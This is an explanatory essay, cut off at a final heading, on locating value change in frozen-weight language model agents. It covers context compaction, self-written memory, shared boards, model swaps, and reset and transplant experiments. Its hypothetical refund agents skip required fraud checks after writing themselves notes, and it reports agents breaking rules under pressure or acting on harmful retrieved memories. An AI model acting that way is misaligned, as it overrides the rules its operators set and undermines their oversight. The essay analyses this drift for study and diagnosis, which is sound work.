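# Where value change resides when language model agents have frozen weights

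## What can still change in an agent whose weights are frozen?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the continuations. The weights stop changing when training stops, so a user who corrects a chatbot doesn't change them. Researchers call the weights frozen when they stay the same throughout the period under study.

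Models in commercial use have frozen weights most of the time, for practical reasons given in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). Changing the weights takes training infrastructure, risks erasing existing skills, and requires new evaluation and safety checks each time. If a provider puts a newer model behind the same product name, the weights have changed, so it is no longer a case of frozen weights.

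An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a database search or a payment system. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives a similar definition. An agent's behaviour can change a lot while its weights stay fixed. For example, it may start to favour speed over caution, or customers over the company's rules. People who try to measure values use "value" to mean a stable tendency of this kind, inferred from what an agent says and does in test situations. Whether a shift in such a tendency counts as value change is disputed. Either way, if the weights are frozen, the cause of the shift lies somewhere outside the model.

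### One turn, step by step

Take an agent that handles refund claims for an online shop. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches no photograph.

Before the model runs, the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, assembles the text the model will receive. It starts with standing instructions, such as the refund policy, which the company wrote once and the software loads every time. Notes the agent saved in earlier sessions may follow. The software may also select items from a larger store because they seem relevant to a broken lamp, or the agent may search the store itself. This selection is called retrieval. The claim comes after these. The context is all the text the model receives for one response.

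The model now generates tokens, some of which may form a tool call, such as a request to look up the parcel in the courier's records. In the loop that *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes, the software intercepts that call, runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. The loop repeats until the model emits a token that ends its turn. By then the agent has approved the refund, refused it or asked for a photograph.

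The agent's stored text may also change. In one design, from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), an extra call to the model after every session edits the agent's notebook using that session's conversation. Tablan and colleagues similarly have the agent review a finished case and store one rule of the form "WHEN this situation, THEN do that". Other products let the model write at any point while it works. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets it create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions.

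The next session starts with an empty context, which has to be assembled again. Each turn can be written as P(action | context, weights). With the weights fixed, only the context and random token sampling can change the action, so a saved note affects behaviour only if it enters a later context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes state as inert if an agent writes it but never reads it. Locating a change therefore means finding where the text responsible for it is stored between responses, and what would have to be restored to undo it.

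The software that assembles an agent's input also affects its behavior. Zhang and colleagues used nine small coding tasks, each of which required the agent to follow one rule. They delivered the same rule file in different ways and ran each task four times per delivery method. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they changed only the file's name, from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md. On three of the tasks, the agent went from following the rule in all four runs to following it in none, because the software ignored files named AGENTS.md. Four runs per task is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop on three separate tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md, starting with version 2.1.277. A routine software update can therefore change which rules an agent follows without changing the rules or the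 weights.

### Four places where a change can sit

An agent's context grows throughout a session, and everything in it can affect the next response, including a customer's threats, a string of approvals, or an instruction given hours earlier. When the context nears the model's limit, many agents use compaction, replacing it with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Compaction can change the agent's behaviour if the summary leaves something out. Claude Code rereads its main instruction file from disk after compaction, but an instruction that a user gave only in conversation may be lost, according to Anthropic's documentation. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found only one, Google's Gemini CLI, that checks its own summary for lost information.

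Standing instructions are also part of the context, although they are stored in a file between sessions. Rombaut does not count such files as memory because people write them and the agent never does. If a manager edits the refund policy in an instructions file, the agent's context changes from the next session on.

**The agent's own memory, with retrieval.** Persistent memory is text stored outside the model that one agent can read in later sessions. OpenAI, for instance, describes ChatGPT's improved memory as a summary of relevant context that the system continually updates. Both the stored text and the selection from it can change. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a conversation, whichever comes first, and opens more detailed notes when a task seems to need them. A note may therefore have no effect until it is first retrieved,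 which can be months after it was stored.

Stored text can improve an agent's performance even when its weights are frozen. Tablan and colleagues gave a customer-service agent 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. Without memory, the agent could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but retained nothing between attempts. With an initially empty memory, and feedback only on whether it had handled each case correctly, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that baseline. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Because the agent repeated the same tasks, the experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases. It also measured competence rather than priorities. Still, a rule such as "WHEN a customer reports damage, THEN approve" would reach the model in the same way as a rule about account types.

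Such a rule can arise without anyone intending it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, distinguish semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a stored fact, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working. Simple errors can also produce such a rule. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report that an automatic memory file in a system they document held three false entries, which were plausible enough to survive until a later audit. They do not report how often this happens.

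It is also hard to say how many agents in use have a memory of this kind. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found 269 that deal with retrieving it and 200 that deal with writing it, but only 27 with any means of rolling back decisions based on it. Those figures describe research, not products. Rombaut's reading of source code gives a better idea of the products. Six of the 13 coding agents had some form of persistent memory, although in one of them, Aider, it was configuration written by the user. Five had none, and four of those five exist mainly to run benchmarks, where each task is supposed to start fresh. Memory now seems common among tools for daily work. Claude Code's self-written notes, for example, are on by default in sessions on a user's own machine.

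**The shared scratchpad.** Several agents may read and write one store, such as a board, wiki, folder or common memory, so an agent can act on a lesson from a case it never handled. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents use at once, some with read-only access and others with write access. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* covers Claude Tag, an assistant that works in workplace chat channels. It explains that a decision recorded in one public channel is available when somebody asks in another, and that anyone in a channel can change its memory.

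Shared text can carry over between different models. Tablan and colleagues let two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, each read the memory store that the other had built. Compared with using no memory, Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Claude's by 7, so the same text may not affect every model equally.

The **composition** of a population of agents can still change, meaning which agents are in it and which models, prompts and memories they have. Changing the membership can change how the population behaves, even if no single agent behaves differently from before. Suppose a company runs ten agents on model A and replaces five of them with agents on model B. Each model's weights are still frozen, but the population's are not, because half of its agents now run on different weights.

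Such a swap can be as simple as choosing another model from a menu. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents. Nine of them, typically products for businesses, explicitly let the customer choose among models from different providers. A company can also change the composition without changing the weights, for instance by retiring some agents and copying one whose notes it likes.

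### Ten refund agents

Suppose the online shop runs ten copies of one model. The copies have identical weights, so any difference between them has to come from text or chance. Each keeps its own notebook, and all ten can read and write on a common board. Every morning a supervisor opens each agent's session with the day's guidance, which includes a rule that if a damage claim comes without a photograph, the agent must check it against the courier's records before paying.

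The shop receives 1,000 claims a week, 100 for each agent. The agents immediately approve the 600 that have a photograph. The other 400 go through the check, and half pass, which brings the total to 800 approvals, or 80 per cent.

Three months later the rate is 90 per cent. The agents now approve 200 of the 400 claims without looking anything up. They still check the other 200 and approve half, so the week's total is 600 + 200 + 100 = 900. If the claims are of the same kind as before, at least four histories would produce this figure.

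In one, the cause is in the context. Customers have started pasting long chat transcripts into their claims, so each agent's context now fills up by midday. The software then compacts it into a summary that keeps the open cases but drops the supervisor's rule. So every agent checks claims in the morning but approves them without checking in the afternoon.

The cause could also be in the agents' own memories. After returning customers complained about delays, each agent wrote its own note to approve such customers without a check. Retrieval brings up the note whenever a claimant has ordered before, which is true of half the claims without photographs. The note contradicts the morning's rule. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may pick one arbitrarily when two instructions conflict, and in this scenario the agents follow the note.

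The common board could be responsible instead. One afternoon, when the courier's database was down, an agent posted that claims under 40 dollars should go through without the lookup. The database was back the next day, but the post stayed up, and all ten agents read it. Half of the claims without photographs are for less than 40 dollars.

In the last history, the company has moved five of the ten agents to a cheaper model. These five get the same guidance each morning, but they tend to approve any claim that sounds plausible. The other five check claims exactly as they did in the first week. Each agent sees 40 claims a week without a photograph, so the five on the cheaper model let 200 through each week.

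The manager's weekly report shows the same change in all four histories, from 80 per cent to 90 per cent. An audit of the payments that reported only a total would not distinguish them either, because each history produces the same 100 refunds a week that a check would have stopped. But the repairs have little in common. Repeating the rule after each compaction fixes the first case but does nothing about a stale post on the board. Wiping ten notebooks does not make the cheaper model check more often.

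## Is this a change of values, or the same values meeting new input?

Take the history in which each refund agent wrote itself a note to approve returning customers without a check. The manager might say that the agents now care less about fraud. An engineer could answer that the model's values are the same because its file hasn't changed in three months. They may agree about every payment and every line of stored text but disagree about what "values" applies to, so they would measure different things.

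Let f be the frozen model, x a task, and m the stored text loaded with the task, so that the agent's behaviour is f(x, m). Over the three months, the stored text changes from m₀ to m₁, and the agent's behaviour changes from f(x, m₀) to f(x, m₁). The engineer uses "values" to mean f, which is constant, while the manager uses it to mean how the agent behaves across tasks with its current stored text, behaviour that may have changed a good deal.

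### The case for one fixed function

The engineer starts from the fact that a frozen model can adapt only through its input, a premise that *Memento-Skills* (2026) shares. On this fixed-function view, a model's values are its pattern of responses to every context it could receive. In the first week, that pattern already included skipping the check when a note recommends doing so, but this hadn't been seen because nobody had written such a note yet.

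Economists have made a similar argument about people. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, broadly understood. For example, people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which the economist Alfred Marshall had attributed to a stronger taste. In Stigler and Becker's model, people want "music appreciation", which takes time and skill to produce. Listening builds the skill, so each hour yields more appreciation, which counts as a fall in its price relative to other pleasures. People then consume more of it, although their tastes have not changed.

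In the refund shop, the notebook takes the place of the listener's skill. Stigler and Becker prefer this kind of explanation for a practical reason. An economist who explains behaviour by a change in tastes tends to stop there, while one who assumes constant tastes has to keep looking for what else changed. Likewise, a manager who decides that the agents have become lax may replace the model, while one who assumes that f is constant has to keep searching until they find the note.

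The assumption is also better supported for a frozen model than for a person, because anyone with access to the model's weights can compare them with last year's copy, while nobody can check whether a person's tastes have stayed the same.

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) also offers some experimental support. The researchers gave a March 2023 version of ChatGPT a standard questionnaire on ten personal values, and before each question they placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as jazz or heavy metal. Changing the genre significantly shifted the scores on nine of the ten values. If that counts as value change, a model's values change many times a minute and the term isn't much use. Kovač and colleagues recommend studying how the values a model expresses vary across contexts, which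 is close to treating the whole pattern as the thing to describe. Their model is old, and questionnaire answers are only statements, so current agents may be steadier.

The fixed-function view is weak because f contains far too much, including the model's grammar, its knowledge of lamps, and the way it would write a fraudster's dialogue for a novel. All of this is constant because the file is, but that doesn't make "values" a good name for it. The view also rules out value change in a frozen model by definition, so no experiment could count against it. One could describe a person in much the same way, as a fixed newborn brain responding to everything that has happened to it since, yet people still say that someone's values changed between twenty and forty.

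### The case for the deployed system

A model needs tools, instructions and somebody's authority to spend money before it can issue a refund. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, therefore analyzes the configured system, which consists of the model, the software around it, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The philosopher David Chalmers draws a similar boundary in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which belongs to a thread of conversation and memory and is distinct from the abstract model. On this deployed-system view, the same model with ten different notebooks could be ten agents with different values.

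In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) makes the best-known argument that memory matters for values in particular. Herd argues that developers will give agents memory because an assistant that can't learn on the job is hard to employ. Most of what an agent stores, such as which folder a report belongs in, will only help it pursue the goals it already has. But some beliefs change what the goals apply to. Suppose an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves that conclusion. It will then act on its goals very differently, even though nobody has edited them. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes vegetarian.

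Saved conclusions can also feed later reasoning. Herd expects that an agent that reflects on its own goals might move towards a more coherent set, and thinks it is hard to predict which set. A notebook differs in this way from a paragraph about jazz, because the agent helps to write m. Part of the input to the fixed function is therefore the function's own earlier output, so a tendency can sustain itself.

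Herd had little evidence for such shifts in 2025, mostly anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, and called for proper tests. The engineer could also explain the examples without a change in values. The child may always have minded harming animals and only learned a new fact about food. Herd writes that new beliefs can "functionally" change goals, which is compatible with that reading. The argument does show that a stored belief can change behavior as much as a new goal would. Calling the result a change in the agent's own values also requires a reason to count the stored text as part of the agent.

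In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and she walks there from memory. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, since his notebook guides his actions just as memory guides hers. They then imagine Twin Otto, whose body is identical to Otto's but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there instead. On their view, the two men have different beliefs because of a difference in their notebooks, outside their heads.

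Two refund agents with the same weights and different notebooks are in nearly the same position, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compares Otto's notebook to an agent's external storage. Clark and Chalmers argue mainly about beliefs, though, and mention desires only in passing. They also require that Otto almost always consult the notebook before acting when it is relevant, have easy access to its contents, and trust what he finds. More tentatively, they add that he must have endorsed the entry earlier.

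Agents often fail these conditions. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) found that agents on a trip-planning task saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once per run, and the search returned at most eight. By Clark and Chalmers' standard, a notebook that the software loads every morning is much easier to count as part of a refund agent than an archive that a search seldom reaches.

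The philosopher Brie Gertler raises a main objection in *The Narrow Mind*. She points out that the notebook affects Otto's walk only by giving him a conscious belief about the address. If Twin Otto misread "51st" in his notebook as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street like Otto. Given Otto's current thoughts, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of his walk. Being a cause of his action doesn't make the notebook part of his mind, since the sidewalk is also a cause.

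The objection fits language model agents even better than it fits Otto, because a saved note can affect an agent only through its context. But Inga's stored memories also work through her current thoughts, and Gertler accepts that, strictly speaking, they aren't part of her mind either. On this view, an agent would have no values overnight and would get new ones each time a context was ready. Only the weights would persist, which leads back to the fixed-function view. That may be right as philosophy of mind, but the manager wants to know what the agents will do tomorrow, which depends on the notebook's contents as well as the weights.

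### Telling a changed value from a learned fact

Even on the deployed-system view, most notes shouldn't count as changing an agent's values. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) distinguishes preference changes caused by new information alone, by new information and altered prior beliefs, and by both of these together with changed basic desires. Reading an agent's note isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. Suppose one refund agent has stored "the fraud team moved to floor 3" and another has stored "customers dislike being checked". Both notes make factual claims, and both may be true.

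The most informative test uses tasks in which the right action is the same with or without the note. When a visitor asks where to find the fraud team, the right answer depends on the note about floor 3, so a new answer shows only that the agent has used the note. But when a customer claims for a broken lamp without a photograph, the shop's rule requires the agent to check the courier's records before paying, wherever the fraud team sits and whatever customers like. The note about floor 3 should not change how often the agent checks. If the note about customers reduces the checks from 98 claims in 100 to 60, the agent has begun to favour customers' comfort over the rule. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on tasks where memory should make no difference.

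The test works only if someone has decided beforehand what the right action is. If the shop had told its agents to check claims unless doing so would upset the customer, the note would be relevant evidence, and an agent that skipped the lookup because of it would be following instructions.

The next test is whether the shift carries over to unrelated tasks, such as handling a supplier's invoice with new bank details when no customer is waiting. If the agent with the note about customers also pays the invoice without confirming the account, its tendency to check things has weakened in general. If only refunds change, it has picked up a bad rule for refunds, which is a narrower change and perhaps a borderline case. The note about floor 3 should have no effect on invoices. However, an effect on many tasks is weak evidence of changed values by itself, because a note that the courier's database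 is down would affect every task that uses the database, even though it only reports a fact.

Requiring persistence rules out passing effects, such as an agent approving one claim because the customer in that conversation was furious, but it doesn't separate the two notes, since either could stay in a notebook for years. A stricter version of the test is to remove the reason for a behaviour and see whether the behaviour remains. An agent that learns the fraud team is back on floor 2 should send the next visitor there. Suppose a customer then writes that she is happy to wait while the shop checks her claim. If the agent with the note about customers goes back to checking the courier's records, it was using the note as information about what customers want. If it still skips the lookup, the tendency has continued even though the fact behind it no longer applies.

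Finally, the shift should appear in what the agent does as well as in what it says. When asked about good practice, the agent might say that customers dislike checks but still look up every parcel, in which case it is only repeating its notes. It might also recommend checks and then skip them. However, the note about floor 3 also affects both words and actions, since the agent gives the new floor when asked and sends visitors there. So agreement between words and actions, like simple persistence, helps to exclude false alarms but doesn't distinguish a value from a fact.

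On these criteria, the note about floor 3 is a factual update. The note about customers could be a factual update or a change of values, and only the agent's behaviour can show which. If the agent skips required lookups and pays unconfirmed invoices, and keeps doing so after customers have said they don't mind the delay, it seems reasonable to say that the deployed system's values have changed. If it only apologises more often for the delay, it has learned something about customers.

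### What turns on the dispute

The engineer would want a map of f, showing how the model responds across many possible contexts, including notebooks that no agent has written yet. Such a map is valuable to a developer whose model will run in thousands of shops, because a weakness found in one copy is present in all of them. But anyone can only sample it. A hundred possible notes, each present or absent, make 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) notebooks, even before varying the order or wording of the notes, and a developer who tests only with an empty notebook covers just one of these.

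The manager would want to know f(x, m₁), the system's current tendencies. Testing each agent on a few hundred claims could give a decent estimate. But each estimate covers only one agent with its current notebook, so ten agents with ten notebooks need ten measurements, and each may go out of date when the agent writes its next note. The manager also couldn't use a good result today to predict how the agents would respond to a bad note next month.

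To fix the problem, the engineer might look for a model that follows the lookup rule whatever its notes contain, while the manager would delete the note. Either repair could bring the lookups back.

Both sides can still agree that the weights are the same as in the first week, and that the model was already disposed to respond to such a note in this way. They can also agree that, on claims where the shop's rule requires a lookup, the agents look up fewer parcels with the note in their contexts than they would without it. Both should reject the statement that the model has learned to care less about fraud, and the statement that nothing important can have changed because the weights are frozen. And both can predict that if someone removes the note and anything the agents later wrote because of it, and changes nothing else, the lookup rate should return to its old level, apart from random variation.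 Testing this prediction requires removing the note and running the agents again, because the payment logs can't confirm it.

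## How can a change be traced to one location?

Rerunning the agents can show which text caused a change, provided that only one location differs between the runs. Researchers arrange this in two ways. In a reset, they return one location in a changed agent to its earlier state, which tests whether the change depends on that location. In a transplant, they put the contents of one location from a changed agent into an unchanged one, which tests whether those contents are enough to produce the change.

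### Resets and transplants

Suppose the agents' own notes about returning customers halved their checks on claims without photographs. The manager restores one agent's notebook to its first-week contents, leaves the board, the morning guidance and the model unchanged, and gives the agent a batch of old claims. The agent checks all of them, so the change depended on the later notes. If the stale post about claims under 40 dollars had been the cause, the agent would still have checked only half.

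For the transplant, the manager copies the three-month notebook into an agent that is otherwise in its first-week state. That agent starts approving returning customers without a check, so the notebook is enough to cause the change.

The two tests give the same result here because there is only one cause. Suppose instead that the agent had written the note in its notebook and also posted it on the board. Resetting either one alone would change nothing, since the agent would still read the other copy. The manager might conclude that neither location matters, although transplanting either one would show that it is enough to cause the change. Now suppose the note says "for returning customers, follow the board" and the rule about skipping checks is on the board. Then either reset brings the checks back, but neither transplant alone removes them. A manager who ran only one kind of test would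 get one of these cases wrong.

The effect of a transplant also depends on the model that receives it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and short memory of three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. They tested each model five times on each of 96 items from regulated fields, challenging its first decision before recording the final one. The added text raised compliance with the rules by 5.8 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B, to 97.1 per cent. In GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the estimated effects were −0.2 and +1.2 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Because the models received the persona and memory together, the experiment doesn't show which of them raised Gemma's compliance.

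The location under test can be as small as one stored memory. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which of several retrieved memories led an agent into a harmful action. The researchers restore the agent's saved state from just before the action and let it continue twice, once with its memories unchanged and once after a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove the suspect instruction. Both runs share the model, the state of the tools and environment, and the random seed, so a difference between them should come from that memory. Rewriting the memory keeps its harmless facts and structure, so the test is narrower than deletion. It also takes a lot of computation, because an agent with five retrieved memories needs five extra runs for each action. Because the method alters one memory at a time, it would tend to miss cases where two memories contain the same bad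 advice.

### What a full reset can show

If the manager clears the notebooks, the board and the conversations all at once, the result won't show where the change was located. If the model and software are the same as in the first week, and every text is back in its first-week state, then the context and weights in P(action | context, weights) are the same as before, so the lookup rate has to return to its old level, apart from sampling noise. This would happen whether the cause was a bad summary, a notebook or the board.

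A full reset is still useful for checking that everything that was supposed to stay constant did. If the agents keep skipping lookups afterwards, something outside the listed texts has changed. The provider may have updated the model, a new version of the software may load different files, or someone may have forgotten to clear a store. In the history where the company moved five agents to a cheaper model, those five would keep skipping lookups right after the reset.

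*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a planned study of agents whose instructions someone edits and later restores. One measure divided the change that remained after restoring the instructions and clearing the memory by the change that the edit alone had caused. But an agent with restored instructions and an empty memory sends the provider exactly the same input as an untouched agent, so the remaining change would be zero, or close to it, whatever effect the memory had. Tallam noticed this before the study and added a comparison between agents with restored instructions, with and without the memory.

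### When two locations interact

Tallam sorts what can change in a long-running agent into five layers: its original training, its later alignment training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any further changes to its weights. With frozen weights, only the self-description and the memory can change. The self-description is a file that the software loads into every context, like the shop's refund policy. A person can read it, compare versions and restore an old one in seconds. Tallam worries that by then the agent may have stored memories while using the edited version. Restoring the file leaves those memories in place, a problem Tallam calls a ratchet.

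The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The original self-description asked for careful and thorough advice that is open about uncertainty. The edited one asked for short, decisive advice with few caveats. To build up a memory, Tallam sent the agent messages from a team in a hurry, including one that asked it to remember that speed and momentum mattered more than completeness, and let the software decide what to store. The agent then advised on five workplace problems, such as an odd-looking payment request that fell just below the threshold for manual review. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the decisive style. The average scores were:

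| | No memory | Accumulated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited instructions | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Tallam reports the share of the shift that remained after the original instructions were restored. The full shift was from 2.0 to 7.0, and the agent scored 5.4 with the original instructions restored, so the share is (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The effect of adding the memory depends on whether the instructions have already changed, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that memory caused 68 per cent of the change. Adding the memory to an untouched agent raises its score by 3.4 points, from 2.0 to 5.4, but adding it after the instructions have changed leaves the score at 7.0. Editing the instructions adds 5.0 points if done first and 1.6 if done after the memory is added. Taken separately, the two changes add 3.4 + 5.0 = 8.4 points, although the total shift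 is only 5.0. Either change can produce the overlapping 3.4 points without the other, so the scores alone are not enough to attribute them to one change.

One convention, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is to average each change's effect over the two orders. Memory then gets (3.4 + 0)/2 = 1.7 points and the instructions get (5.0 + 1.6)/2 = 3.3, which add up to the full 5.0. This divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the result of any repair. In an agent with both changes, clearing the memory leaves the score unchanged, restoring the instructions lowers it by 1.6, and doing both lowers it by 5.0. Deciding what to fix requires those numbers, so it is better to report all four cells than any single share. The pattern also resembles the case of the note that the refund agent copied to the board, since each change is enough to produce most or all of the shift and resetting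 either one alone doesn't remove much of it.

Some of the overlap may come from the scale. Answers under the edited instructions averaged 7.0 on a scale that ends at 7, so every answer got the top mark and adding memory could not raise the score. Tallam's judge model also scored thoroughness, where there was more room for change. The untouched agent averaged 7.0, the agent with edited instructions 4.4, the agent with memory alone 4.0, and the agent with both 3.8. Adding memory therefore lowered the score by 3.0 points under the original instructions but by only 0.6 under the edited ones, where it could still have fallen by 3.4. This suggests that the overlap is probably real, at least in part. On thoroughness, though, the share of the change left after restoring the instructions is 3.0/3.2 = 0.94 instead of 0.68, so the ratio depends a lot on which trait the judge scores.

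Ceilings like this can hide a difference completely. Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A judge model rated the answers at least 4 out of 5 for commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the added persona and memory. In the scenarios, agents with the added persona and memory still broke the rules in 3 to 6 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The opening question alone would have shown no difference between the agents.

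The score of 5.4 is supposed to represent memory alone, but the agent formed that memory while the edited instructions were in force, and they may have influenced what it stored. Part of the 3.4 points could then be an effect of the instructions through the memory. Separating the effects of memory and instructions would require another agent that received the same messages under the original instructions. The messages also explicitly asked for fast and confident answers. An agent that remembers this request and complies may only have learned what this team wants, like the refund agent that noted that customers dislike checks.

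The experiment was also small, with five tasks and one model family. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with a single whole-number score per task. The judge model's input also identified the active self-description, which might have biased its scores. This matters less for the comparison between 2.0 and 5.4, because the active description was the same in both. Tallam presents the result as a narrow proof of concept, which seems right.

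Tallam then ran a pilot with 240 responses, from two models (gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), four conditions, ten tasks and three repetitions. The pilot replaced the judge with numerical measures of how far each answer was from the untouched agent's answer to the same task. It also replaced the agent's own memory with a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. On the measure based on meaning, 78% of the shift remained after restoring the instructions for gpt-4o-mini, and 80% for Haiku.

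Nothing in the 50 items favoured decisive advice, although the result looks like a replication on two more models. Under the original instructions, the items alone moved gpt-4o-mini's answers 0.149 away from the untouched agent's, and the edited instructions alone moved them 0.153. For Haiku the distances were 0.145 and 0.130. Irrelevant text therefore changed the answers about as much as new instructions did. It also made them shorter, from about 1,580 characters to 575 for gpt-4o-mini, perhaps because the stored answers were short. Tallam concludes that the pilot's results could come either from a memory that carries the edited behaviour forward or from a general disturbance of the context. Some of the distance may also be ordinary variation. The pilot compared each of the untouched agent's answers only with itself, which gives a distance of zero, so it didn't measure how far two such answers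 normally differ. Tallam's planned larger study, with 2,700 responses, includes a condition with meaningless filler of the same length as the memory, which should help separate the effect of the memory's content from that of a general disturbance.

### Swapping memories and personas between agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, carried out transplants on a larger scale. They built a simulated society of fifty agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona (a written description of a character) and a memory it wrote itself. The agents had no task, but they could post on a public feed, send private messages and talk in groups. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total, to distinguish recurring patterns from accidents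 of a single run.

At eleven scheduled points over 65 hours, the researchers archived each agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings. They then rebuilt the agent from the archive and put the test questions only to this frozen copy. The agent in the running world never saw the questions, so it couldn't store them or mention them to anyone. Frozen copies also allow clean comparisons, because a researcher can start several versions of an agent from an identical state and change one thing in each.

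For the transplants, Alisch and colleagues ran a separate world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. They paired this agent with twenty of the ordinary ones. In each pair they made one copy with the ordinary agent's persona and the authoritarian agent's memory, and another copy with the authoritarian persona and the ordinary agent's memory. Every copy went through 40 tasks that yielded 105 measures of behaviour and personality. The researchers then calculated how far each copy lay from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the farthest point that the unmodified authoritarian agent reached. The averages form another two-by-two table:

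| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues say that transplanting either the memory or the persona moves the recipient about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' average of 0.187, the memory transplant covers (0.604 − 0.187)/(0.898 − 0.187), or 59 per cent of the distance, and the persona transplant covers 53 per cent. The memory transplant moved agents farther than the persona transplant did in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average gap was only 0.037 on the scale (p = 0.02).

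The order of the changes matters much less here than in Tallam's experiment. The authoritarian agent's memory adds 0.417 to an agent with an ordinary persona and 0.331 to one that already has the authoritarian persona. The authoritarian persona adds 0.380 to an agent with ordinary memory and 0.294 to one that already has the authoritarian memory. Each keeps most of its effect when the other is present, perhaps because the scale still had room at the top. These figures measure distance from the centre but not direction, so an agent with a mismatched persona and memory might have become unusual without becoming more like the donor. A plot of the two main dimensions of the data makes this less likely, because it places the swapped agents between the ordinary population and the donor.

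The main limit is that all twenty pairs share one donor, in one world and on one model. Twenty recipients are good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on who receives the memory, but they are weak evidence about other donors. A milder character's memory might change a recipient much less. The donor also wrote its memory under an authoritarian persona, so the memory may partly restate that persona. The experiment therefore shows that a memory can carry a difference from one agent to another, but not that experience created the difference. Swapping memories between two copies of the same persona from different runs of the world would better test whether experience created it, because only their histories would differ.

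Alisch and colleagues also tried transplants in a live world. They restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state three times and ran each version for 24 hours. One version was unchanged. In another, an ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history. In the third, the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's memory and history. The authoritarian agent had gone silent before the restart, and in the unchanged version it took no actions, while the ordinary agent took 49. With the authoritarian agent's memory and history, the ordinary agent also took no actions, and its written reasoning was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own in all 45 turns. With the ordinary agent's memory and history, the authoritarian agent took only 4 actions, but its reasoning was closer to the ordinary agent's in all 43 turns.

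In both directions, the agents' reasoning followed the transplanted text more than the persona they had kept. But the memory and the conversation history were transplanted together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the effect. The history might be enough by itself, since language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text and silence is a simple behaviour to copy.

A further restart, which swapped the memory and history of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, was more informative. The agent that received Leonard's memory and history sent 1,148 directed messages, compared with 53 in its own unchanged version. The agent that received Jacquelynn's kept replying to Mary, Leonard's regular partner, because the platform stores the list of accounts each agent follows. The swap hadn't changed that list, so Mary's posts still arrived, and the tie to her was partly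 preserved. In the refund shop, a customer database could likewise continue to mark some people as trusted after every notebook was reset.

Different behaviours can also depend on different locations. In the four agents that received another agent's memory and history, the choice between private messages and public posts moved 93 per cent of the way to the donor's, on average. In the two that received only a new persona, it moved 13 per cent of the way. The number of actions moved 54 per cent of the way in both groups. These figures are rough because there were so few agents, but they are a reason to test several behaviours before attributing a change to one location.

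### Controls that every test needs

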